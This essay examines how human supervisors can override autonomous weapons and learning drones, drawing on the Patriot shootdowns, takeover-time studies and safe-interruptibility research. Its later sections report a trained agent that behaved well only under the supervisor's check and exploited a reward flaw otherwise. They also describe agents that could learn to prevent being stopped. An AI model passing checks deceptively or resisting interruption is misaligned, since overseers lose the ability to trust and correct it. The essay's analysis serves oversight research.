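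Confirmations show the supervisor which drones have received the new order. She can wait until all twelve have confirmed before telling them to switch, which shortens the time when some follow the old order and others the new one. But if each drone has a 95 per cent chance of receiving and confirming the order at the first attempt, all twelve will do so only 54 per cent of the time, and one jammed drone can delay the other eleven. For an emergency stop, each drone should stop at once and confirm afterwards.

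A confirmation can also arrive too late to be useful. The Boeing crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the TCAS advice, partly because the radio frequency was busy. The BFU recommended sending TCAS advice to controllers automatically, which would remove the need for a spoken report. But *TCAS RA Reversal*, another aviation-safety article, warns that TCAS may have reversed its advice by the time the controller sees it.

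Numbering orders protects against messages that arrive in the wrong sequence. If order 7 is "attack" and order 8 is "return", a drone that receives 8 first can discard 7 when it arrives. Each order then has to make sense without the ones before it, because a drone that missed the previous order can't reliably carry out "resume the previous task". Two commanders also need to share one sequence, or both may issue an order 9. If the control station restarts and begins again at 1, drones waiting for order 9 will ignore all orders, including "stop", that it sends with lower numbers.

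## Whether a human supervisor can override in time

Even a correctly numbered "stop" order has no effect until the supervisor decides to send it. In the earlier table of intervention times, she has three seconds to notice a wrong turn and four to decide what to do. She might manage that in the first ten minutes of a shift, but probably not after six hours without a drone error.

### Why watching is slower than doing

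Unlike someone steering by hand, a supervisor first has to work out what has gone wrong. Watching for rare events is also tiring. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane of the US Army asked how to keep air-defence crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s, recounts the question in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long periods when nothing happens. They notice the abnormal case later, take longer to start acting, and gradually lose the skill they need to respond. He bases this on earlier research and long experience, not on new measurements.

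A supervisor who is called away has to rebuild her understanding of the situation when she returns. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, tested a display that listed the events a drone team's commander had missed. Participants made more accurate decisions with it, especially in complex situations, but took longer to resume their task. That delay is acceptable if the supervisor has a minute to act, but not if she has only ten seconds.

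A supervisor also has little reason to doubt a machine that is usually right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on AI agents in civilian work, describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. Some of this trust is reasonable, because after 500 correct targets in a row the supervisor can expect the next one to be correct too. But a system that is wrong 0.6 per cent of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 attempts, so her experience can't rule out an error rate that would matter a great deal in a war.

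### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20, and individual drivers' times vary more than these means do. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, looking away from the road, or taking over for the first time in the experiment. They also took longer when the situation was less urgent, or when the car gave only a visual signal instead of a sound or vibration.

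Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they were only watching and 6.1 seconds when they were also reading.

Weapon designers shouldn't copy takeover times from driving studies. A car usually alerts the driver to take over, whereas a weapon that has misidentified a target gives no such signal, so its supervisor has to notice the error herself. An air-defence crew also relies on a computer's interpretation, displayed as symbols, while a driver can look up and see the road. Driving studies typically measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes, which can happen before she understands what is wrong. Braking is reasonable for most road hazards, but halting an interception can get the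 people the battery protects killed. These differences suggest that correctly overriding a weapon usually takes longer than taking over a car, although the driving studies can't show how much longer.

### The veto window

With a veto window, a system acts after a set time unless somebody stops it. Patriot's automatic mode is similar, because it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as a "man-in-the-loop" override, but by the definitions used here the operator is on the loop.

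Suppose a supervisor needs at least three seconds to check a target, plus an extra time that averages five seconds and follows an exponential distribution. Most checks are then fairly quick, but a few take very long. Her chance of finishing one check within a window of W seconds is

1 − e^(−(W−3)/5)

for any W above 3. If several targets appear at once and all their windows start together, she has to check them one after another. The table gives her chance of checking the single wrong target in time if she takes them in random order.

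| Length of window | One target | Two targets | Four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 75% | 47% | 24% |
| 20 seconds | 97% | 87% | 55% |
| 30 seconds | over 99% | 97% | 81% |

A 20-second window that looks safe in a test with one target fails almost half the time with four. The supervisor also has to recognise the error. If she recognises 80 per cent of wrong targets, her chance of a correct veto with four targets falls from 55 to 44 per cent.

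Suppose a supervisor stops 80 per cent of the false alarms she checks and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the necessary engagements. If 20 of the system's 100 targets are false alarms, she correctly stops 16 of them and wrongly stops 4 of the other 80, so 80 per cent of her vetoes are right. If only 10 targets in 1,000 are false alarms, she correctly stops 8 and wrongly stops about 50, so only 14 per cent are right. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer false alarms for each necessary engagement she could wrongly stop. A commander who sees that six vetoes out of seven were mistaken may tell crews to stop using them, and the remaining false alarms will then go through.

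### When the machine acts first

People also adapt to how long a machine waits for them. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues studied 36 volunteers who guided spaceships to planets by drawing routes on a tablet. A new ship appeared every two seconds. In some games, an automated aid drew a straight line to the right planet if the player hadn't drawn a route within two seconds. The aid didn't account for obstacles or other ships, but the player could redraw its routes.

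| Average per five-minute game | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 126 | 23 |
| Routes redrawn by the player | 22 | 44 |
| Score | 5,802 | 8,043 |

Players let the aid draw routes first and then corrected them, although Goodman and colleagues had expected players to keep drawing most routes themselves and leave the aid only what they couldn't manage. Players needed 2.6 seconds on average to choose a ship and draw its route, so the aid was usually faster.

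The score rose by 39 per cent, so watching and correcting was a good strategy in this game. But a player could redraw a bad route at any time until the ship crashed or left the screen, whereas an operator has far fewer chances to correct a missile after launch.

Goodman and colleagues then used a computer model to estimate the effects of other delays. When the aid waited no more than 2.6 seconds, the simulated players drew between 2 and 20 per cent of the first routes. When it waited between 5.6 and 11.6 seconds, they drew between 50 and 95 per cent, but their workload rose and the score fell.

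However, this result depends largely on the model's assumptions. With no data on other delays, Goodman and colleagues assumed that each extra second made players about 10.6 percentage points less likely to let the aid handle a route. Between delays of 2 and 11.6 seconds, this adds up to slightly more than 100 points, enough to turn a player who always waits for the aid into one who never does. Slowing a machine down may well keep people involved, but measuring how much would require an experiment with real players at several delays.

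### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, of which nine hit enemy ballistic missiles and two hit these two aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counts three friendly-fire incidents because it includes a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since no attacking missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

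Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no general role against aircraft. About 60 batteries operated in airspace where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly shot down two of these aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties, but it needed to stop only nine enemy missiles, so the two errors made up 18 per cent of its engagements. A supervisor with the abilities assumed above, and enough time to check every target, would on average have stopped 1.6 of the two mistaken engagements and 0.45 of the nine necessary ones. Nearly four in five vetoes would have been right, so the crews had much better reason to doubt the system than their training suggested.

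#### What the crews could see

The control station showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sent coded signals that friendly aircraft should have answered. The Defense Science Board found that this identification system performed very poorly, as in many training exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". A crew that doubted an icon had little independent information to check it against.

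The crews also had little time. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a weak source, give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The crews had less time than that, because the radar had to detect the missile first and the interceptor needed time to reach it. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't give the number of seconds either crew had.

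The stakes also discouraged a veto. According to estimates in the slides, failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch would kill 10, holding fire would save lives on average only if the crew were at least 99 per cent sure that the target was friendly.

#### Why the crews trusted the system

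When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was much less likely to encounter a friendly aircraft. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2003, Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

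The Army also gave crews less training and put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft. The Defense Science Board describes a "largely automatic" operating protocol and operators who had learned to trust the software. It notes that this design would suit heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq involved few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft.

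#### From standby to ready

In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules permitted the battery to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley's 2017 account gives the steps that followed:

1. Batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until a launcher returned to ready status.
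2. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement.
4. The batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted target, found the F-18 and destroyed it.

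The standby order had changed the system from one that fired unless somebody stopped it to one that fired only on a human command. But the same command both prepared a launcher and released a missile. The tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Training him to react faster would not have helped, because he didn't realize there was anything to stop. Separate commands for preparing a launcher and releasing a missile would probably have given him the second look that commanders wanted.

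Hawley's two accounts of the F-18 differ. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor had then found the F-18 by chance. The Defense Science Board's summary is too brief to settle the question. The two accounts call for different checks. If the aircraft itself was on the screen under the wrong label, a closer look at its speed and path might have revealed the mistake. If the track was false, the crew needed to ask whether any other radar had detected a missile.

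Investigators also disagreed about whether the tactical director could have stopped the attack after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board of inquiry decided that the available evidence should have led the director to do so. It recommended a reprimand. Hawley accepts that an abort was technically possible but argues that nobody had a clear reason to order one. He calls the board's finding hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit the F-18.

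After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its authorisation before every launch, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately for the units Patriot was supposed to protect, no more missiles came.

The Army later added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He doesn't say how often they occurred, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

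### Checking AI-generated targets in 2026

The current dispute concerns software that finds targets for people to approve. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in Washington. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and other research and policy organisations, but none from the Pentagon. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told members human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

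The US military confirms that it uses AI to sift large amounts of data. In March 2026, the head of US Central Command said these tools process data "in seconds" and help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the tools also flagged potential targets in the war with Iran.

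Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had replied to the Pentagon's critics before the hearing. In spring 2026 he told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said that AI was not making lethal decisions. This answers the charge that nobody approves the strikes, but the witnesses question whether approval amounts to control. To judge that, it would help to know how long reviewers spend on each target, what they can check it against and how often they reject one. None of these public statements gives this information.

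Critics most often cite the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Common Dreams reports at least 175 deaths, while Lyngaas cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children killed. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams summarises. The school had once been part of the neighbouring military base, which US forces were attacking. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had selected the school and whether a person had checked the target, but nobody has publicly established that AI contributed to the mistake. If outdated information caused the mistake, giving a reviewer more time with the same file might not have helped. The reviewer would have needed a recent picture or another independent source, as the Patriot crew needed a second radar.

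The enemy sets the deadline when a missile is on its way, but a commander planning to bomb a fixed building can usually give reviewers another hour. The argument that humans are too slow is therefore much weaker for fixed targets than for missile defence. A mobile launcher that may drive away falls in between.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He was arguing that the department's rules on autonomous weapons need updating, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Detection and flight would take up much of those 90 seconds, leaving little or no time for a person to check the target.

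Critics also disagree with the military about when to address the problem. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot case supports this only in part. Its all-or-nothing automatic mode was a design decision that crews had to accept, but commanders changed the launch procedure during a war, without making sure everyone understood what the "ready" order would now do.

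### Testing the supervisor

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined 240 documented testing practices to see whether such promises can be kept. They conclude that existing methods can support claims about what an agent will do within set limits, but not about how a whole system will behave in use.

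Richard and colleagues also argue that agents make supervision harder. When agents delegate work to one another, activity speeds up and failures have consequences sooner, so the operator has less time to intervene. An operator's presence therefore does not prove oversight. This argument is plausible, but the researchers did not time any operators. They deliberately left out assessing human supervision because it requires experiments with people and a stable record of how the system performs.

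A direct test would insert wrong targets into realistic exercises without warning the crew and count how many the crew stops before the point of no return. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a crew catches more than 90 per cent of wrong targets takes at least 29 trials without a miss, because a crew that catches exactly 90 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. The trials also have to match the number of simultaneous targets and the length of shift that the crew will face in war. If the agents keep a memory that changes their behaviour from week to week, a result from last month may no longer apply.

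## How interruption affects scripted systems and trained agents

After a crew stops a mistaken attack in an exercise, what the drones do next depends on whether their software is scripted or trained. An interruption can also change how a trained agent behaves later if it is still learning.

### One stop command in a scripted controller

Suppose a drone's flight program has six states: flying to the area, searching, attacking, holding, returning and landing. One state is active at a time, and a table lists which commands the program accepts in each state and which state follows. When the supervisor sends "stop" during an attack run, the program takes these steps:

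1. It reads its current state, which is "attacking".
2. It looks up "stop" in the row for that state. The table permits the command and gives "holding" as the next state.
3. It runs the clean-up for leaving an attack, which locks the weapon, deletes the target and tells neighbouring drones that this one has dropped out.
4. It enters the safe state, in which the drone circles at 200 metres and accepts only "resume" and "return".
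5. When "resume" arrives, it checks the battery and position, then goes to "searching" instead of back to "attacking".

If one line in the last step instead returned the program to "attacking" with the target still stored, the drone would head for the buses as soon as the pause ended. The safe state, circling, protects the people below but drains the battery and exposes the drone to enemy fire. It therefore needs an exit that doesn't depend on the supervisor, such as flying home when the battery runs low.

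The procedure fails if the drone is in a state that nobody provided for. Suppose an update adds a state called "following", in which the drone copies another drone's movements, and the programmer forgets to specify what "stop" does there. The program may discard the command without an alert. A catch-all rule that sends every unlisted case to "holding" would usually be better, but it can't suit every state that somebody might add later. Holding requires the drone to circle, which it can't do if it has just left its launch tube and its wings are still folded.

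With seven states and eight commands, the table has 56 entries, and an engineer can check each one. But the weapon and the radio also have states. If the weapon has five and the radio has four, there are 140 combinations of states and, with eight commands, 1,120 cases to check. A computer can run that many tests quickly, but somebody still has to decide the right outcome for each case.

A stop can also arrive when an action is half done. Suppose the program arms the weapon by opening a bay door, setting the fuse and then recording "armed". If the stop arrives after the fuse is set but before the record is made, the clean-up finds no "armed" record and doesn't disarm the weapon. The drone then circles with a live weapon that the supervisor's display shows as safe. Programmers can prevent this by having the program record "arming" before it sets the fuse, so that the clean-up disarms any weapon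 that might be armed. They could also make the program finish arming before it responds to a stop. If arming takes two seconds and the stop arrives at a random moment in that time, this adds an average of one second to the intervention time, and the program still has to disarm the weapon afterwards.

Restarting can cause errors too, since stored targets go out of date and old code can run again, as it did at Knight Capital. But if the stored data are correct, a script follows the same rules after an interruption as before it.

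### The same command in a trained agent

If a neural network flies the attack run instead, there is no table with a row for "stop", so engineers put a scripted layer between the network and the motors. When the stop command arrives, this layer blocks the network's output and flies the circle itself. The stop is as predictable as before, but difficulty arises when the layer hands control back to the network.

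If the policy is fixed, the network does not learn from the pause. But if all its training flights ran from launch to target without a break, it has never received input from a drone circling at 200 metres with the target behind it. It will still produce motor commands, with no indication that they may be less reliable than usual.

Many policies also carry a memory of recent observations. After a 60-second pause, a truck driving at 15 metres a second may be 900 metres from its remembered position. Engineers could keep the network running during the pause to update its memory, but the memory would then include a minute in which the drone did not carry out the network's commands, a situation that may also be absent from its training. Clearing the memory instead would erase the drone's record of which vehicles it had identified as buses.

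#### Starting from an unfamiliar situation

Several experiments from 2026 suggest how large such effects can be, although they use civilian robots, mostly in simulation. *RoboRecover* (2026) starts robot policies mid-task, in states that arise when execution goes off course. One policy succeeded in 98.8 per cent of trials from normal starting positions but in only 48 per cent from these off-course states. The policy that recovered best succeeded in 64.4 per cent, although it did slightly worse than the first from normal starting positions. A high success rate from normal starting positions is therefore weak evidence that a drone will perform well after a pause.

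A smaller disturbance does much less harm. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten trained policies on a simulated robot arm that carries out five instructions in a row. A push on the arm lowered the success rate by 5.6 percentage points on average. The effect of a pause probably depends on how far the holding pattern takes the drone from the states in its training.

The main experiment ran each case three times: with nothing changed, with a change in place when the instruction began, and with the same change arriving while the arm was moving. The changes included a shifted camera, different lighting and a block in a new place. The averages for the ten policies were:

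| Condition | Instructions completed |
|---|---|
| No change | 69.9% |
| Change in place from the start | 60.5% |
| Change while the arm was moving | 63.0% |

A change made mid-movement did slightly less harm than the same change present from the start. The gap came from changes to what the camera saw, which lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-movement. When an object moved or something disturbed the arm, timing made no detectable difference.

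#### Resuming or starting again

After a pause, engineers can let the agent resume from where it is or send it back to an earlier point. Pakdamansavoji tested the second option by returning the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction while leaving the camera's view changed. All ten policies scored 3 to 20 points lower than when they carried on from where they were. An arm already halfway through a movement had less left to do with the changed view, while the rewound arm had to restart the instruction in the same remaining time. Because the test reset the arm and the memory together, it doesn't show what resetting the memory alone would do.

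*RoboRecover*, by contrast, recommends returning to an earlier state as a simple and effective remedy. The two findings are compatible because the robots in *RoboRecover* had already gone wrong, whereas many of Pakdamansavoji's were making good progress. A drone that was flying correctly when somebody paused it should probably resume from where it is, and one that the supervisor stopped because it was going wrong should return to an earlier state.

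#### Old plans and new orders

Some policies plan several actions at once and execute them before taking new input. One of the ten policies, X-VLA, plans 30 actions and executes 20 of them. When the camera's view became distorted, discarding X-VLA's queue removed most of the advantage it had from being in mid-movement, because the queued actions were planned from a clear picture and their replacements from a distorted one. After a long pause, however, the old plan is more likely to be wrong. At ten actions a second, 20 queued actions would control up to two seconds of flight based on the situation before the pause, so the scripted layer should probably delete them.

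Outdated plans explain only a small share of the failures that occurred when the target block moved. The arm passed through the block's old position in 27 of the 150 failures, and it usually turned towards the new position within a few steps. But the policies received information about the scene throughout, so this doesn't show how they would perform after a minute without new information.

Other policies continue with the old sequence. *PRTS* (2026) describes trials in which people moved objects while a robot was working. The π0 policy largely kept replaying fixed phases of the task, and all three disturbances to a block-placing task disrupted it. The paper's own policy adapted better, but its developers chose the trials and reported no success rates. In another trial, after the robot had assembled three gears, people moved one back and the robot put it in place again. The developers count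 this as a success, but if a supervisor had moved the gear on purpose, the robot would have undone the correction.

Redirecting an agent may disrupt it more than changing its surroundings. In Pakdamansavoji's exploratory tests, a revised instruction was the only change that did more harm in mid-movement than at the start, by 9.4 points. The sample was small (230 cases across all the policies), and the confidence interval ran from 3.6 to 16.4 points. The result is plausible, though, because progress towards the old goal may not help with the new one, and may even hinder it.

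Switching between tasks seems easier. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents interrupted a series of navigation tasks to carry out a more urgent one, then returned to the series. The baseline agent succeeded in 37 per cent of all tasks and in 41 per cent of those immediately after a return. The study had no uninterrupted runs for comparison, and the simulator repeated the next instruction when the agent returned. The agents also finished their current task before switching, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop.

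A second interruption had no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues trained an agent with extra weight on resuming. Its success after the second return was 15 points lower than after the first in two sets of tasks, but 22 points higher in the third.

None of these experiments freezes an agent for a minute and then lets it continue, as a pause would do to a drone. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts a policy from a recorded failure, keeps the original instruction, and varies the positions of the objects and the gripper. Engineers could adapt this method to start from recorded pauses instead. If 299 resumptions in a row succeeded, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent would fail, but only for pauses like those they had tested.

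### When the agent is still learning

An agent that keeps learning also learns from interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside.

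If the rewards are multiplied by ten, the robot earns 10 for fetching a box, 6 for sorting, and 0 for a trip that ends in the rain. The owners want it to learn that going out is better, but whether it does depends on a detail of the learning method.

Sarsa and Q-learning, two standard learning methods, estimate the total reward that follows each action. Suppose a robot goes outside, where it can fetch a box, worth 10, or come back in, worth 0, and its owners make it come back in when it rains. To update the estimate for "go out", both methods use the value of a next action. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, while Q-learning uses the best action available, even if the robot did something else.

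| Trip | Action taken outside | Value used by Sarsa | Value used by Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the box | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Come back in (imposed) | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Come back in (imposed) | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | Fetch the box | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 5 | 10 |

With Sarsa, going out is worth 5 and staying in is worth 6, so the robot stays in. With Q-learning, going out is worth 10, so the robot goes out. The table assumes that the robot has already learned what fetching a box is worth and that later rewards count in full. With Sarsa, the robot would also go out if interruptions ended fewer than 40 per cent of trips.

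Q-learning has a drawback while the rain continues, because its robot averages 5 per trip when it could earn 6 indoors. Its estimate is right only if the owners regard the interruptions as external to the task. Drones shouldn't learn to avoid missions that instructors interrupt to practise using the stop button. But if instructors recall drones because a route is under fire, the drones should learn to avoid it, and the reward should include the danger itself so that they can learn this without relying on the recalls.

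### What safe interruptibility guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption by three elements: a trigger I, such as a pressed button; a probability θ that a triggered interruption takes effect; and an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", that temporarily replaces the agent's own. After a history h of observations and actions, the agent takes action a with probability

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

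Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. If somebody presses the button (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy otherwise.

The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, θ can be raised towards 1 in a way that still lets the agent learn to act optimally for a world without further interruptions. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. Because the definition is based on rewards, an interrupted agent may learn different actions as long as they are equally good.

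Q-learning meets the strong version under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The agent gives new experience less and less weight, but not so quickly that it stops learning too early.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own policy increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

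Because of the last condition, interruptions can't always take effect during training. If somebody always stops a robot at the same door, it never learns what is behind it. One schedule that works sets the probability that an interruption takes effect to θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores one stop command in ten after 100 visits, and one in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes this rarer but slows exploration. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but nobody should train a drone with live weapons this way. The condition that the agent can get from any state to any other also fails outside a simulator, because a crashed drone cannot try again.

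Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. The modified version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one, so once it had learned to prefer fetching the box, it would use the value of that action on a rainy trip. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. It is less clear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase its total reward, have an easy fix.

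"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open the problem of scheduled interruptions. An agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again does not prepare for an interruption, even a predictable one. If the supervisor recalls all drones at 2 a.m. every night, a drone controlled by such an agent might start a 20-minute search at 1:55.

### How the agent records an override

The result for Q-learning also depends on how the robot records the interruption. In the table, it records the imposed action, "come back in". If it recorded instead that it had tried to fetch the box and ended up inside with nothing, its estimate for fetching would fall to 5. The best action outside would then be worth only 5, so the Q-learning robot would stay in too. The robot must therefore record the interruption as a different action, not as an unlucky result of the action it chose.

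Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove more generally that Q-learning ignores any replacement of its chosen actions, provided it records the executed action and still tries every action often enough. Whether a method ignores replacement depends on the objective it optimises. Earlier researchers had suggested that it depended on whether the method was off-policy, like Q-learning, which can learn the best policy while following another, or on-policy, like Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy it follows. But Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy method that works much like Safe-Sarsa, ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

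The researchers compared four methods in a small test with a flawed reward. The agent chose between a simulated task, worth 0, and a real one, worth 2, and could exploit the flaw in either for one extra point. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. In 10 per cent of cases, the agent got the task it had not chosen. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

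| Method | Task chosen | Exploits the flaw in simulation | Result in the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Yes | Supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Yes | Supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | No | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, produced an agent that behaved well only in the supervisor's check. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong. A drone's high score under supervision could therefore mean that its agent has learned how to pass the supervisor's checks.

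Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that an agent that loses reward when somebody stops it can gain by preventing the stop. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa avoid this problem by ignoring changes to their actions, but they ignore harmful changes too. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, which then made many of its moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it.

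A drone trained by Q-learning might similarly fail to learn to protect its motors if it recorded the effects of damage the same way as a supervisor's overrides. Designers can avoid this by recording damage as part of the world and overrides as imposed actions. This works only if they can tell damage from overrides, and if the effect of the damage depends only on the situation and the action the policy chose.

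### Why interrupting one learner misleads the others

Making each agent safely interruptible does not guarantee that the group will be. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly, so Bob's car, which is never interrupted itself, learns to follow too closely despite a small penalty. When Adam later needs to brake because of snow, he can't do so safely.

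A numerical example shows how the error enters the data. Suppose two drones earn 1 if they choose the same bridge, north or south, and 0 otherwise. Drone B has learned to go north and does so 90 per cent of the time, trying south in the rest. The supervisor then overrides half of B's decisions and sends it south. Drone A records only its own choices and rewards:

| A's choice | Average reward without overrides | Average reward with overrides | Average after removing overridden steps |
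|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| South | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

While B is being overridden, A learns to go south. If the overrides stop, A and B go to different bridges until further learning brings them together again. Q-learning doesn't protect A from this, because the overrides don't impose any action on A and look like a change in the environment in A's data.

El Mhamdi and colleagues define dynamic safe interruptibility by two requirements. First, the agents must still try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often. Second, the probability of interruption must not affect how an agent updates its estimates, given the current situation, actions and estimates. The definition does not require an optimal final policy, because the best policy for one agent depends on the others and learning may never settle. Interruptions can still affect which stable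 arrangement the group reaches, because they make some situations more common.

Agents that observe every agent's actions can meet this standard with Q-learning. Drone A would then keep separate estimates for "both north" and "A north, B south", and the overrides would not distort either. But twelve drones with five actions each have about 244 million combinations in every situation. Agents that observe only their own actions need far less data, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that they don't meet the standard.

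Their remedy is to signal to every agent when somebody interrupts any of them, and to remove the interrupted steps from the training data. In the example, this restores A's original estimates. However, it can waste data. If the supervisor independently overrides each of twelve drones in 5 per cent of steps, the group must discard 46 per cent of all steps. Jamming could also block the signal.

Removing steps is also risky if the interruption depends on the outcome. If engineers delete every step in which a drone reaches a school, then in the remaining data, the drone will appear never to get there. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that interruptions depend on the situation and the chosen actions but not on what happens next. A real supervisor who waits to see where a drone is heading before she labels the step as an interruption would violate that assumption.

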